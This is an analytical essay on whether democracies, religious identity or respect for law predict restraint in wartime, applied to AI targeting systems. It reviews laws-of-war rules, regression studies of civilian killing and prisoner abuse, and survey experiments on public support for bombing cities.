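# Do professed national values predict restraint in military AI use?

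## What does it mean to say that a country's values predict its restraint?

Political scientists and international lawyers have long asked whether some kinds of state fight with more restraint than others. The question now also applies to artificial intelligence (AI), which armed forces have begun to use to find, choose and attack targets. Governments and technology companies often argue that these tools are safer with one side than with its rivals because that side stands for democracy, a moral or religious tradition, or respect for law. AI warfare is too recent to have a long record, but AI has helped to pick targets in a few recent wars, and historians and political scientists have documented who killed civilians in the wars of the past two centuries and who kept the treaties they had signed.

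The claim under test is that if a side professes certain values, others can expect it to use military AI with restraint. Professed values are what a state says it stands for: its form of government, its moral or religious identity, or its respect for law. Restraint means that a party to a war holds back from violence against civilians or prisoners, or from banned weapons, when it has the means to use them, so a state with no bombers shows no restraint by leaving enemy cities unbombed. The claim is also comparative. It requires that the favored side hold back more than others would in its place, even if it sometimes kills civilians.

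### Three versions of the claim

The version of this claim with the most data behind it concerns regime type, which is where a state lies between autocracy and democracy. Researchers usually score it on the Polity scale, which runs from -10 for the most autocratic states to +10 for the most democratic. The reasoning is that leaders who answer to voters, courts and a free press will be punished for atrocities. If so, democracies should attack civilians less often than autocracies do in similar wars, and the gap should persist when the war goes badly, because that is when restraint means giving something up. If the gap closed under that pressure, it would be strong evidence against the claim. Polity scores measure institutions, so they are evidence about the effects of elections and checks on leaders, and only indirectly about what anyone believes.

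Moral or religious identity is harder to test as a predictor of restraint. Almost every government calls its cause just, so that claim doesn't help predict which ones will show restraint. A usable test needs states that profess different values, or one state whose professed values changed. Suppose an army renounces some practice on religious grounds, such as killing prisoners. The claim that values predict restraint would gain support if that army refrained from the practice, even against enemies outside the faith, while rivals with the same means did not. It would be weakened if armies of the same tradition showed mercy in one war and committed massacres in the next because of some other factor.

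A state professes respect for law by ratifying treaties, which formally binds it to them. It may or may not also have a legal culture, meaning the legal tradition, courts, military lawyers and habits of legal review that shape how its forces apply the law. Evidence that respect for law predicts restraint would include treaty members sparing civilians where non-members in similar wars do not, or lawyers stopping strikes that commanders wanted. It counts against the claim if lawyers mostly approve what commanders already meant to do, or if states keep the rules only while the enemy does. A state that follows this last pattern, called reciprocity, is responding to its opponent's conduct more than to its own values.

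### What the laws of war require

All three versions need some standard of conduct, and the obvious one is the laws of war, also called international humanitarian law (IHL). These are the treaties and customs that limit how wars are fought. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), based in Geneva, promotes them. Its *Main IHL Rules Governing Hostilities* (2017) names three basic rules that protect civilians from the effects of fighting. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions, codifies these rules, and they also apply as custom in wars between states and within them. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) explains each rule in detail.

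Distinction requires the parties to tell civilians from combatants, and civilian objects from military objectives, at all times, and to attack only combatants and military objectives. An object is a military objective if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it would offer a definite military advantage at the time. A truck can therefore be a lawful target while it carries soldiers and stop being one after they get out. Wounded or surrendering combatants are also protected, and Additional Protocol I requires the parties to treat a person as a civilian if there is doubt.

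Proportionality forbids an attack on a lawful target if the civilian harm that the attacker expects would be excessive in relation to the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The test depends on what the attacker could foresee at the time.

Precautions are duties of care. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and methods that minimize civilian harm, warn civilians when circumstances permit, and call off an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, including military considerations.

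None of these rules sets a permitted number of deaths. A strike that kills forty civilians may be lawful, while deliberately shooting at a civilian is a violation even if the shot misses. This makes compliance with the law hard to measure with statistics, which are mostly death counts.

### Intended deaths, collateral deaths and AI

Researchers tend to sort civilian deaths by intent. Intentional killing covers deaths from attacks aimed at civilians and from policies expected to kill them, such as starvation blockades. Collateral harm is civilian death or injury from an attack aimed at a military target.

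A rough calculation by the political scientist Charli Carpenter, in Duck of Minerva's *Tallying Collateral Damage* (2009), shows how much the division between deliberate and collateral deaths matters. Carpenter used a dataset of 100 interstate wars between 1823 and 2003, which the political scientist Alexander Downes had built to study why governments target civilians. Collateral deaths made up 17 percent of civilian deaths between 1823 and 1900 and 59 percent after 1990, and their yearly average rose from 84 to 1,688. Carpenter calls this a first cut. The method counts all the civilian deaths a state caused as collateral if the dataset records no deliberate targeting by that state, and none of them if it does. Carpenter also describes the collateral deaths as legal, but an attack on a real military target can still break the rules on proportionality and precautions.

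Much of the statistical evidence, however, concerns intentional killing, which leaves a gap in the argument from values. Even if democracies seldom massacre civilians, that would not show how many bystander deaths they will accept to hit one target, which is the question AI targeting raises most often.

The question concerns two kinds of technology, autonomous weapons and AI decision-support systems. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. It strikes when a sensor reading matches a stored profile, such as the radar signature of a type of warship. According to the ICRC, the user therefore does not choose, and may never know, exactly what the weapon will hit, or when or where. These weapons don't have to contain AI, and landmines are a crude example. An AI decision-support system is software that proposes or ranks targets for people who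 then decide whether to strike.

Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, describe how the two types of system can kill the wrong person in different ways. If an autonomous weapon mistakes a civilian for a combatant, it attacks unless something prevents it. If a decision-support system makes the same mistake, it leads to harm only if a person accepts the output and acts on it. Automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output over one's own judgment, weakens this safeguard because it can turn the human into a passive approver.

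The line between autonomous weapons and decision-support systems is not always sharp. Blanchard and Bruun cite the American Patriot missile system, which leaves the decision to fire to its operator in manual mode but fires by itself in another mode. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, who both formerly worked on the subject at the Pentagon, argue in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem* that autonomy is a matter of degree, though they hold firmly that decision-support systems are not weapons. Diplomats have been less firm about this. On 4 September 2026 a United Nations expert group agreed to describe lethal autonomous weapons as weapons and technological components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention. Aurel Sari points out in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous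 Weapon Systems* (2026) that, read literally, this wording could include sensors and analysis software that only supply information to a weapon.

To test whether a country's values predict its restraint, researchers need to look at different decisions depending on the system. With an autonomous weapon, people must exercise restraint before activation, when they limit the types of target, the area and the duration. With decision support, restraint depends on how carefully people check each proposal and how much civilian harm they tolerate when they approve one. The ICRC insists in a submission to the United Nations that, in both cases, the humans who use the system have the duty to obey the law. Some deaths will fit neither statistical category. If software labels a shopkeeper as a fighter and an officer approves the strike, the attack was aimed at the shopkeeper, although nobody meant to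 kill a civilian.

### How to read the statistics

Most of the quantitative evidence comes from regression, a method that estimates how an outcome varies with several characteristics at once. Suppose a regression covers 100 belligerents, the outcome is whether each one targeted civilians, and the Polity score, a measure of democracy, has a coefficient of -0.01. The coefficient is the change in the outcome associated with a one-point rise in the score, so each extra point goes with a chance of targeting civilians that is one percentage point lower. The scale spans 20 points, so the most democratic states would be 20 percentage points less likely to target civilians than the most autocratic.

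The standard error measures how much that estimate would typically vary by chance from one set of wars to another. Researchers commonly treat values within two standard errors of the coefficient as fitting the data reasonably well. With a standard error of 0.004, that range runs from -0.018 to -0.002. Because all of it lies below zero, researchers would call the result statistically significant. With a standard error of 0.01, the range runs from -0.03 to +0.01, which is compatible with a very large democratic advantage, no advantage, or a disadvantage.

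This is why the phrase "no evidence" needs care. *Covenants Without the Sword* (Valentino, Huth and Croco, 2011) uses it when discussing treaty signatories' conduct in the interstate wars of 1900 to 2003. The phrase can mean that the true difference is close to zero or that the data are too limited to show one, and readers have to check the standard error to know which. Studies with a yes-or-no outcome often use logistic regression, whose coefficients are measured in the logarithm of the odds. The sign is read the same way, but the size has to be converted. A coefficient of -0.7 roughly halves the odds, which would reduce an even chance to about one in three.

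A control variable is a characteristic that the regression holds constant. Suppose the 100 belligerents are 50 autocracies and 50 democracies, and that 30 of the autocracies but only 10 of the democracies fight wars of attrition, in which each side tries to wear down the other's forces in many large battles. In those wars 60 percent of belligerents target civilians, whatever their regime, and in other wars 20 percent do. Overall, 22 autocracies (44 percent) and 14 democracies (28 percent) target civilians, so regime type appears to predict targeting when the regression has no controls. With the type of war as a control, the regression compares autocracies with democracies in the same kind of war, and the coefficient on regime type falls to zero.

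In this example, regime type predicts restraint without causing it. An outsider who knew only each country's regime type would be right to expect more restraint from the democracy. But that prediction fails once a democracy enters a war of attrition, which is presumably when its neighbors would most like to rely on it. Anyone who asks to be trusted with a new weapon in a future war therefore needs, beyond a past correlation, a reason to think that the values cause the restraint, or at least that whatever causes it will still be present.

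Controls can also mislead. Perhaps democracies stay out of wars of attrition because their voters won't tolerate them. Avoiding such wars would then be one way democracy produces restraint, and a regression that controls for the type of war would hide that effect. Whether to include a control depends on what causes what, which researchers can't determine from the regression itself.

### Problems with the record

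The figures going into the regression are often unreliable, though the example so far has assumed they are sound. Because the historical sources disagree, Downes's dataset gives low, medium and high estimates of the civilians killed by each party in each war. Carpenter's calculation used the medium estimates. A result that holds for only one of the three deserves little weight.

Intent is even harder to judge, because written orders to kill civilians are rare and researchers have to infer intent from conduct. Downes codes a war as involving deliberate targeting if it included indiscriminate bombardment of urban areas, starvation blockades or sieges, massacres, or forced relocation. A war with one massacre can therefore get the same code as a war with a blockade lasting years. Other researchers may use different criteria. It helps when they publish their coding, as Appel and Prorok did in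 *Third Party Actors and the Intentional Targeting of Civilians in War*, because critics can then change a doubtful judgment and check whether the result still holds.

A hundred interstate wars in 180 years is also a small sample, and allies in the same war are not independent cases, because they face the same enemy and often share a strategy. *Civilized Barbarism*, a study of colonial violence, observes that most research on civilian harm covers interstate or civil wars and leaves out colonial wars, which the study estimates killed 25 to 30 million people, 95 percent of them civilians. Britain and France fought many colonial wars while they had elected parliaments at home, so the omission may well make democracies look more restrained than they were.

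Reporting bias probably has the opposite effect. Open societies have journalists, courts, opposition parties and archives that expose their own side's killings, while closed societies suppress such evidence. Suppose a closed state kills 10,000 civilians and researchers can document 40 percent of the deaths, while an open state kills 5,000 and they can document 90 percent. The record will show 4,000 deaths for the closed state and 4,500 for the open one, so the open state will appear to have killed more. A larger sample doesn't fix this, and the standard error doesn't reflect it, because standard errors measure only random error and this error consistently favors closed states. Taken alone, this bias could lead a study to find no difference between democracies and autocracies even when democracies kill fewer civilians.

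The size of the bias varies widely between cases. Nazi Germany was a closed society, but its defeat opened its archives, and few campaigns of killing are better documented. A siege or the bombing of a city is hard for any government to hide. AI targeting is much easier to hide, because the ruins do not show what the software proposed, how long an officer looked at the proposal, or how many civilian deaths the rules allowed.

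## Do democracies fight with more restraint?

Political scientists have proposed two reasons why democracies would spare civilians in war and one reason why they would kill more of them. All three start from something true about democracy, so deciding between them requires evidence from actual wars.

Norms are the explanation for restraint that is closest to the claim that values matter. People in a democracy get used to settling disputes by argument and compromise, and to the idea that individuals have rights. If they carry these habits into foreign policy, they will be reluctant to kill enemy civilians, who have rights too. The political scientist Michael Doyle argued in 1983 that respect for individual rights commits liberal states to obeying the laws of war in full. This theory is demanding, because someone who thinks it wrong to kill the innocent ought to think so even when the enemy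 can't retaliate or the war is going badly.

The accountability theory relies less on people's consciences. Elected leaders can lose office over an atrocity, and they depend on other politicians who may refuse to go along. Chae (2025), in *Military capacity and state-perpetrated killings during internal conflicts*, calls these two pressures voice and veto. They work best when a government is tempted to kill its own citizens. In a war between states, the victims are foreigners with no vote, and accountability protects them only if the leader's voters care about them or fear that the enemy will retaliate. Researchers have used survey experiments to measure how much voters care.

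According to the casualty-aversion theory, the same institutions can make democracies less restrained. Voters want to win, and they want few of their own soldiers to die. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and Randolph Siverson found in 1995 that democratic leaders are especially likely to lose office if they lose a war. Such leaders have a strong reason to order a blockade or bombing campaign that might end the war sooner, however many enemy civilians it kills. Accountability to voters therefore produces restraint only if voters want restraint more than they want the war to end.

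A weakness of this theory is that autocrats fear defeat too. Valentino and colleagues cite work by Hein Goemans, who found that leaders of semi-repressive regimes are more likely than democratic leaders to face exile or execution after losing a major war. Such leaders may well be more desperate to avoid defeat than democratic leaders are. Regime type alone also doesn't determine how many soldiers a state loses. In *Domestic Institutions and Wartime Casualties*, Horowitz, Simpson and Stam (2011) found that volunteer armies suffer far fewer casualties than conscript armies.

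### Civilians in wars between states

In *Democracies Are Less Warlike Than Other Regimes* (1995), the political scientist Rudolph Rummel made an early case for democracies. He argued that researchers should judge how warlike a regime is by the severity of its wars, because counting wars treats a nation that lost a few dozen people the same as one that lost several million. He found that more democratic states fought less severe wars between 1900 and 1987. But if severity means the people a nation lost, this shows that democracies protect their own people, which the casualty-aversion theory predicts as readily as the norms theory does. A test of restraint has to count the civilians a state killed on the other side.

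In an article first published in 2006, Valentino and colleagues studied how many civilians each belligerent intentionally killed in each interstate war from 1900 to 2003. They examined whether this number was related to the belligerent's regime type, its membership of the Hague or Geneva Conventions, and the ethnic and religious differences between the two sides. They controlled for military strategy, war aims, the length of the war, population and the balance of power.

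They found no evidence that democracies killed fewer civilians. Members of the treaties did no better than non-members, even when the member was a democracy or both sides had joined. Ethnic and religious differences did not explain the killing either, even when race and religion were tested separately. States did kill significantly more civilians in wars of attrition, counterinsurgencies, long wars and wars with expansive aims.

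The same regression, run on the same wars, found effects for strategy and war aims, so it should also have detected an effect of democracy of that size. It could still have missed a modest democratic advantage, especially as the median regime score in the data is about -4, well on the autocratic side of the scale. The results held when all cases of occupation were dropped and when the coefficients were re-estimated by bootstrapping, which means drawing many new samples from the data instead of assuming how the errors are distributed. Neither check would catch a systematic error in the death counts themselves.

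Alexander Downes reached less favorable conclusions about democracies. Downes (2006), in *Desperate Times, Desperate Measures*, studied interstate wars back to 1816 and explained attacks on civilians mainly by desperation and the wish to annex territory. Downes (2007), in *Restraint or Propellant?*, found that in the interstate wars of 1900 to 2003, democracies were significantly more likely than other states to kill more than 50,000 civilians. Democracies also killed more civilians in wars of attrition than in their other wars, and in wars of attrition they killed about as many as autocracies did, perhaps more.

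This is roughly what the casualty-aversion theory predicts, but Downes calls the support "qualified" because a related prediction failed. The prediction was that leaders who fear defeat would choose wars they could win quickly, and that quick wars would kill few civilians. Downes did not find that choosing such wars led democracies to kill fewer civilians.

Kinsella (2008) reviewed Downes's later book on the subject in *Targeting Civilians in War and Killing Civilians* and wrote that Downes had decisively shown that desperation leads both democracies and nondemocracies to victimize civilians. "Decisively" is a strong word for a regression on about a hundred wars. Both datasets do fit the claim that democracies are no better than nondemocracies, but they differ on whether democracies are worse.

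### Why the two datasets disagree

Valentino and colleagues say they can't identify precisely why their results differ from Downes's, since he built a separate dataset. Of the differences they considered most important, the first they list is that Downes's 2006 analysis measures whether a state victimized civilians, while theirs measures how many it killed on purpose. Unlike a yes-or-no measure, a death count distinguishes one massacre from a long blockade, but it depends on the accuracy of historical estimates. If sources disagree about a death toll by a factor of ten, it may be safer to record only whether a state attacked civilians.

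Downes's 2007 article also uses numbers of deaths, but its findings differ from those of Valentino and colleagues. One possible reason is that Valentino and colleagues took the logarithm of death tolls to stop a few enormous totals from dominating the result. On a logarithmic scale, going from 1,000 deaths to 10,000 counts as much as going from 100,000 to a million. Suppose that four autocracies each kill 10,000 civilians, while two democracies kill 1,000 each and two others kill 100,000 each. The average logarithm is the same for both groups, so a regression would show no effect of regime type. Yet half of the democracies killed more than 50,000 people and none of the autocracies did. Both findings could therefore be true, because democracies may be no different on average and still turn up more often among the states that kill on a very large scale.

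The two studies also measure military strategy differently. Valentino and colleagues record the share of a war that a belligerent spent on each strategy. In the Boer War, for example, the Boers fought conventionally from October 1899, then used guerrilla warfare from July 1900 until the war ended in May 1902, so they score 70 percent for guerrilla warfare. Downes puts strategy in one category or the other. This difference matters because his case against democracies partly concerns how they act in wars of attrition, and the result depends on which wars are classified that way.

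Studies also differ in how they treat states that could not have reached enemy civilians. Downes drops them, while Valentino and colleagues keep them. Suppose 8 of 20 democracies target civilians and 6 others never had the chance, while 15 of 30 autocracies target civilians and 2 others never had the chance. If all states are kept, 40 percent of democracies and 50 percent of autocracies target civilians, so democracies look more restrained. If the states that had no chance are dropped, the figures become 57 and 54 percent, and democracies no longer look more restrained.

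Downes is right in principle to drop states that lacked the means to kill civilians, since a state can show restraint only if it could have killed them. But Valentino and colleagues object that it is hard to judge objectively which states had the means, and that the outcome may influence the judgment. A researcher who knows that a state killed no civilians may be too quick to conclude that it couldn't have. Valentino and colleagues instead keep every belligerent and control for the balance of military power. This avoids having to judge each case, but it is imprecise, since a state can be strong overall and still have no bomber within range.

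The definitions also differ. In his 2008 book, *Targeting Civilians in War*, Downes defines civilian victimization to include both strategies that target civilians and strategies so indiscriminate that they predictably kill tens of thousands of them. He criticizes Valentino for treating all deaths from attacks on military targets as unintended. In the Second World War, for example, American radar bombing officially targeted German rail yards, but American officers knew that it amounted to bombing the city. Downes counts those raids as civilian victimization, while under Valentino's rule the deaths would be collateral. Heavy bombers were largely a weapon of rich industrial states, several of them democracies, so Downes's broader definition probably covers more of the harm democracies do to civilians. It is also more relevant to AI targeting.

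### Prisoners of war

In wars between states, the best evidence for democratic restraint concerns prisoners. A 2012 study by Geoffrey Wallace, another political scientist, examines how states treated captured soldiers in 79 interstate wars between 1898 and 2003. Wallace counted each state's treatment of each enemy's soldiers as a separate case, so Britain's treatment of Argentine prisoners in the Falklands War is one case and Argentina's treatment of British prisoners is another. He left out states that took no prisoners or had no say in how their coalition treated prisoners. He rated each captor on execution, torture, denial of legal rights, forced conscription, hard labor, and housing and food, and used the worst of the six ratings as the overall level of abuse, which could be low, medium or high.

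Wallace found that democracies, defined as states with a Polity score of 7 or more, were less than half as likely as other states to commit high-level abuse when other characteristics were held at their averages. The result held under several definitions of democracy. Reporting bias is unlikely to explain it, since that would make democracies look worse. However, the coding is rough, as assistants who rated the cases independently agreed only about 70 percent of the time.

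There are also many exceptions to the average difference between democracies and autocracies. About a quarter of democratic belligerents treated prisoners brutally, and just under a quarter of autocratic ones treated them fairly well. French forces abused Chinese prisoners badly in the Boxer Rebellion, while autocratic Russia and Japan treated captives relatively humanely in their war of 1904–05. Other factors mattered at least as much as regime type. A war of attrition roughly doubled the chance of high-level abuse, a plan to annex territory tripled it, and high-level abuse by the enemy more than doubled it.

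Wallace suggests that democracies protect prisoners, even though they don't spare civilians, because the enemy can retaliate against their own captured soldiers. Any state that sends an army abroad puts its soldiers within the enemy's reach, and elected leaders have to answer to those soldiers' families. Democracies tend to fight on foreign soil, so their civilians are much harder to punish in return. When both sides held prisoners, democracies were 19 percentage points less likely than other states to commit high-level abuse, but the difference was not statistically significant when only one side did. This pattern supports accountability over norms as the explanation, because a prisoner's rights don't depend on whether his own side has taken captives.

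The evidence on motives is thin, though. Wallace tested several such conditions, and none of the more complex models fitted the data significantly better than the simple one. One result is also evidence against the casualty-aversion theory, or at least suggests that it applies only to civilians. Wallace estimates that in wars of attrition, where Downes found that democracies behaved worst, they were 34 points less likely than other states to abuse prisoners severely. The estimate is not statistically significant, but it is the opposite of what we would expect if hard-pressed democracies abandoned all restraint.

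If fear of retaliation is what protects prisoners, the finding gives little reason to expect similar restraint toward civilians under an air campaign. Those civilians hold no prisoners they could retaliate against, and air attacks expose very few of the attacker's soldiers to capture.

### Mass killing and civil wars

Democracies also appear more restrained in several studies of killing inside a state's own borders. In 2003, Barbara Harff found that autocracy raised the risk of genocide and political mass murder, based on cases since 1955. Valentino and Huth, who later found no democratic advantage in interstate wars, reported with Dylan Balch-Lindsay in 2004 that democracy made mass killing less likely. In 2007, Kristine Eck and Lisa Hultman published new data on the civilians that governments and rebels deliberately kill in armed conflicts, and found that autocratic governments killed more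 than others. In 1997, however, Matthew Krain found no consistent relationship between regime type and the onset or severity of genocides.

Chae ran a more recent test with data from the same project as Eck and Hultman's. It covers 60 governments and 195 rebel groups in internal conflicts from 1990 to 2011. Each observation is one government facing one rebel group in one year, and the outcome is whether the government deliberately killed at least 25 civilians. Governments did so in 35 percent of the observations.

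In Chae's simplest regression, the coefficient on democracy is large but not statistically significant (-1.289, with a standard error of 0.821). Chae rescaled the Polity score to run from 0 to 1, so the coefficient compares the most autocratic states with the most democratic. Taken at face value, it means that if the most autocratic states had an even chance of killing civilians, the most democratic would have a chance of a little over one in five. Within two standard errors, the odds for democracies range from about a twentieth of the autocratic odds to 40 percent above them. This is weak evidence that democracies are less likely to kill civilians, and it doesn't rule out that democracy makes no difference.

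Chae found a clearer pattern after allowing the effect of military capacity to vary with regime type. Capacity combines the number of soldiers, total military spending and spending per soldier. In the most autocratic states, raising capacity one standard deviation above its average increased the chance of government killing by 27.8 percentage points. The increase was 9.6 points in states halfway along the scale, while in full democracies the chance fell by 8.7 points. The effect changes from an increase to a decrease at a Polity score of about +5. Chae's explanation is that a strong army is better at doing whatever its government wants. Its better discipline and intelligence mean it kills fewer people by mistake or out of desperation, but it is also better at killing civilians when a government wants them dead and will face no consequences.

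This is perhaps the most encouraging result about democracies for anyone worried about new weapons, since it suggests that democracies can become stronger without becoming more dangerous to civilians. But Chae found a similar split by ethnicity. With regime type held constant, greater capacity raised the chance of killing by 15.6 percentage points when the rebels represented an ethnic group excluded from political power, and lowered it by 6.1 points when they did not. Accountability seems to protect the people a government must answer to, and enemy civilians in a foreign war are in much the same position as the excluded groups.

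*The uncounted dead* (2025) examines the same release of the conflict data that Chae used and shows that its coding rules consistently treat civilian deaths from government airstrikes and shelling as incidental to battle. One of the paper's two examples is Sri Lanka, whose army, as Chae describes, shelled the area around a declared no-fire zone in 2009. A government that modernizes its forces and moves from massacres on the ground to bombardment could therefore appear to stop killing civilians. This might account for some of the apparent improvement in strong democracies.

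Chae also used a human-rights scale based on Amnesty International's reports. On that scale, the same rise in capacity worsened the score by 0.65 points in full autocracies and by 0.01 points in full democracies. This measure still shows harm in autocracies but no longer shows a benefit in democracies. Read cautiously, these results suggest that a stronger army makes autocracies more dangerous to their own people but makes little difference in democracies.

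### How much depends on the world wars?

The two world wars account for so much of the killing in the interstate data that critics may suspect they produce the whole result. Valentino and colleagues, who found no effect, had given these wars extra weight by splitting each into several battlefronts. When they removed all of those battlefronts and ran the analysis again, their results remained consistent.

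Downes's finding that democracies more often kill over 50,000 civilians is less secure. Few states have killed that many in a war against another state, so a handful of cases can decide the comparison. One is Britain, whose bombing of German cities killed about 300,000 people by Downes's count. The threshold also doesn't show how far a state exceeded it, so Britain is in the same category as Nazi Germany, which killed civilians by the million. The finding can therefore be true even if the worst killers, by a wide margin, were autocracies.

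That second fact supports a more serious objection, that regime type mattered more in the world wars than Downes allows. He attributes much of the worst killing to the wish to annex territory. But if dictatorship made Germany and Japan more likely to launch wars of conquest, then controlling for war aims hides part of dictatorship's effect, and democracies would deserve some credit for not starting such wars.

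How much credit a democracy deserves for its war aims depends on what one wants to predict. There is good reason to count war aims as part of a regime's record when predicting which states will try to seize a neighbor's land. But the claim that a democracy will use a weapon with restraint is about how it fights, so the comparison should be between states fighting similar wars. The objection also applies better to Germany's record in the east than to the general pattern, because Britain and the United States attacked German and Japanese cities without planning to annex either country.

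Evidence from colonial wars, which the interstate datasets leave out, points the other way. *Civilized Barbarism* compiles 193 cases of colonial war between 1816 and 2003. Three-quarters of the states in those wars targeted civilians, compared with less than a third of states in interstate wars.

Downes found that democracies do not appear to kill fewer civilians in more recent wars. This weakens the argument that the historical record no longer applies because, since about 1970, democracies have faced television coverage, human-rights organizations and new treaty rules, and have acquired weapons that can hit a single building. Wallace's results on the treatment of prisoners are slightly more favorable to democracies. He estimated that democracies were 23 percentage points less likely than other states to commit high-level abuse in wars after 1949, but the difference was not statistically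 significant. Across all states, the chance of such abuse was 44 percent higher after 1949 than before.

The wars against Iraq in 1991 and 2003 look like better evidence of change, because the United States did not set out to kill civilians in either. In 1991 American aircraft bombed the Al-Firdos bunker in Baghdad, which planners thought was a command center, and killed 200 to 300 civilians sheltering inside. According to Downes, officials immediately declared Baghdad off-limits to further strikes, and aircraft hit few targets there for the rest of the war. The accountability theory would predict that reaction. But Downes notes that the United States was winning quickly against a much weaker enemy, so it gave up very little by sparing Baghdad. He is unsure whether it would show such restraint against a powerful enemy.

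### Wars since 2003

The large studies of interstate war described here all stop in 2003, before the wars in Yemen, Syria, Ukraine and Gaza. Case comparisons cover these later wars, and can follow a single air force closely but can't show how typical it is. In *A New Autocratic Way of War?*, Bales and Mutschler (2025) argue that democracies use precision weapons to avoid hitting civilians, while autocracies use them to hit civilians and the things they live on. Autocracies do this, they argue, because censorship and the lack of real elections shield their leaders from the political consequences.

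The main case in *How precision weapons make civilian suffering the point* is the air war that Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates fought in Yemen. The paper cites the Yemen Data Project, which recorded more than 25,000 air raids between 2015 and 2022. Over a third hit civilian sites, such as farms, markets, hospitals and water plants. The targets of another 39 percent could not be identified, so the real share may be much higher.

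The same two air forces also flew in the American-led coalition against Islamic State in Syria, under American intelligence, targeting rules and operational control, and their strikes there focused more narrowly on military targets. Bales and Mutschler take this as a sign that a democracy in charge can restrain its autocratic partners. They may be right. The comparison usefully holds the pilots' governments constant, but the enemy and the stakes were different. Saudi Arabia was trying to defeat a hostile movement on its own border in Yemen, and had much less at stake in Syria. The case also shows that the same autocracies can fight very differently depending on whose rules they follow. In Yemen itself, attacks on civilians declined for a time under international scrutiny after the murder of the journalist Jamal Khashoggi, although neither government had become more democratic, and rose again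 when United Nations monitoring weakened.

Israel's war in Gaza is the obvious counterexample. Bales and Mutschler accept that Israel is still formally a democracy and that its campaign, which combined AI-assisted target generation with a high tolerance for civilian deaths, caused immense harm. They suggest that the erosion of Israeli democracy may be part of the reason. V-Dem, a research project that rates political systems, has downgraded Israel from a liberal democracy to an electoral democracy, which holds real elections but has weaker checks on the executive.

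This may be right, but it makes the theory harder to test. If researchers look for democratic erosion only after a democracy has killed many civilians, they will usually find some, and then no war could count against the theory. For a fair test, they would need to rate each country's institutions before the war and specify in advance how much erosion is enough to matter. They would also need to separate the effect of erosion from the other explanations that Bales and Mutschler mention, including the trauma of the 7 October 2023 attack and Hamas's use of dense urban terrain. If Bales and Mutschler are right that restraint depends on courts, parliaments, the press and military lawyers, holding elections is not enough to show that a country will fight with restraint. Its neighbors would have to judge whether those institutions could still obstruct the government during a war.

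## Do citizens hold their governments to restraint?

The accountability theory depends on voters who object to killing foreign civilians even when it might help win the war. Ordinary polls are a poor test of this because people can say that civilians should be safe without giving anything up. Political scientists therefore use survey experiments, in which they randomly assign people to read different versions of the same story and compare the answers. Because the assignment is random, a large difference between the groups' answers almost certainly comes from the difference between the stories.

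### Soldiers' lives and civilians' lives

Sagan and Valentino (2017), in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, tested whether Americans would still accept the choice President Truman made in 1945. In July 2015 they showed a representative sample of Americans an invented news story. In the story, Iran attacks an American warship in the Persian Gulf after the United States imposes sanctions, and Congress declares war. The president can either send troops on to Tehran, where about 20,000 American soldiers would die, or try to end the war by dropping a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city, which would kill about 100,000 civilians.

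*Does the Noncombatant Immunity Norm Have Stopping Power?* reports that 56 percent of respondents preferred the nuclear strike to the invasion. In a separate group, who read that the air strike would kill the same number of people with conventional weapons, 67 percent preferred it to the invasion. The 11-point gap suggests some aversion to nuclear weapons. But the second figure matters more here, because it means that at most a third of Americans opposed bombing a city full of civilians with conventional weapons.

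Sagan and Valentino also asked whether people would approve if the president ordered the strike. This question tests the accountability theory more directly, since voters mostly judge decisions that leaders have already made. According to The National Interest's *Americans Support Use of Nuclear Weapons If It Saves Lives*, just over 59 percent would support a nuclear strike whether it killed 100,000 Iranian civilians or two million. Approval was also a little higher than preference, so some people who would not have chosen the strike would still have backed a president who did.

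Respondents' reasons are hard to reconcile with the idea that democratic citizens extend individual rights to foreigners. Stanford News' *Public opinion unlikely to curb a U.S. president's use of nuclear weapons* (2017) reports that support for a nuclear strike on Iran was associated with a belief in retribution. A large majority of those who favored the strike said that the Iranian people were partly responsible for it because they had not overthrown their government. These respondents applied the democratic idea that a people is responsible for its government to people who could not easily vote theirs out.

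An earlier experiment suggested that Americans judge nuclear weapons mainly by results. In *Atomic Aversion*, Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013) found that willingness to use them rose sharply when they were better than conventional weapons at destroying an important target. Even opponents of their use seemed to think largely of their own side, since their main fear was that an American strike would set a precedent for other states to use nuclear weapons against the United States or its allies.

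Some scholars replied that Americans are unusually hawkish and that other Western publics take the prohibitions on using nuclear weapons and targeting civilians more seriously. *Kettles of Hawks* (Dill, Sagan and Valentino, 2022) tested this with an experiment on American, British, French and Israeli citizens. Israelis were the most willing to use nuclear weapons or target civilians, the French and Americans were about equally willing, and the British were consistently the least willing. In every country, though, a majority or near majority would support using nuclear weapons if they worked better than the conventional alternative. All four countries are democracies, so democracy can't explain why the British were more reluctant than the Israelis.

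Dill and colleagues also found that support fell as collateral civilian deaths rose, which seems to contradict the Iran result. A more recent American experiment by David Allison, Stephen Herzog and Lauren Sukin seems to contradict it too. They varied the expected civilian deaths, the chance of success and the type of weapon. Peace Research Center Prague's *What makes a weapon too horrific to use?* reports that respondents preferred strikes that killed fewer civilians even when those strikes were less likely to succeed.

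The most likely explanation is that restraint required a different sacrifice in each study. Allison and colleagues asked people to give up some chance of destroying a target, while Sagan and Valentino asked them to give up 20,000 of their own soldiers. If so, voters may be stricter about an air campaign with AI-selected targets than the Iran figures suggest, because such a campaign puts few of the attacker's soldiers at immediate risk. But a government can nearly always argue that a strike will save soldiers later, and that argument was effective in the Iran experiment.

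### How much depends on the question

Carpenter and Montgomery (2020), the main critics of the Iran experiment, objected in *The Stopping Power of Norms* that it forced people to choose between two terrible options. They repeated a key part of it and let some respondents say in their own words what the United States should do. Most of those respondents rejected both the invasion and the attack on the city, and proposed negotiation, withdrawal or air strikes on military targets. Many could not believe anyone would consider bombing a city, and called it un-American.

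This is good evidence that few Americans would think of destroying a city unprompted, but weaker evidence that they would punish a president who destroyed one. Governments at war choose which options to present, and a president who wanted to bomb a city would be unlikely to tell voters that negotiation might work just as well. Although the forced choice is an artificial way to measure what people want, it may be fairly close to how a government would present the decision to them.

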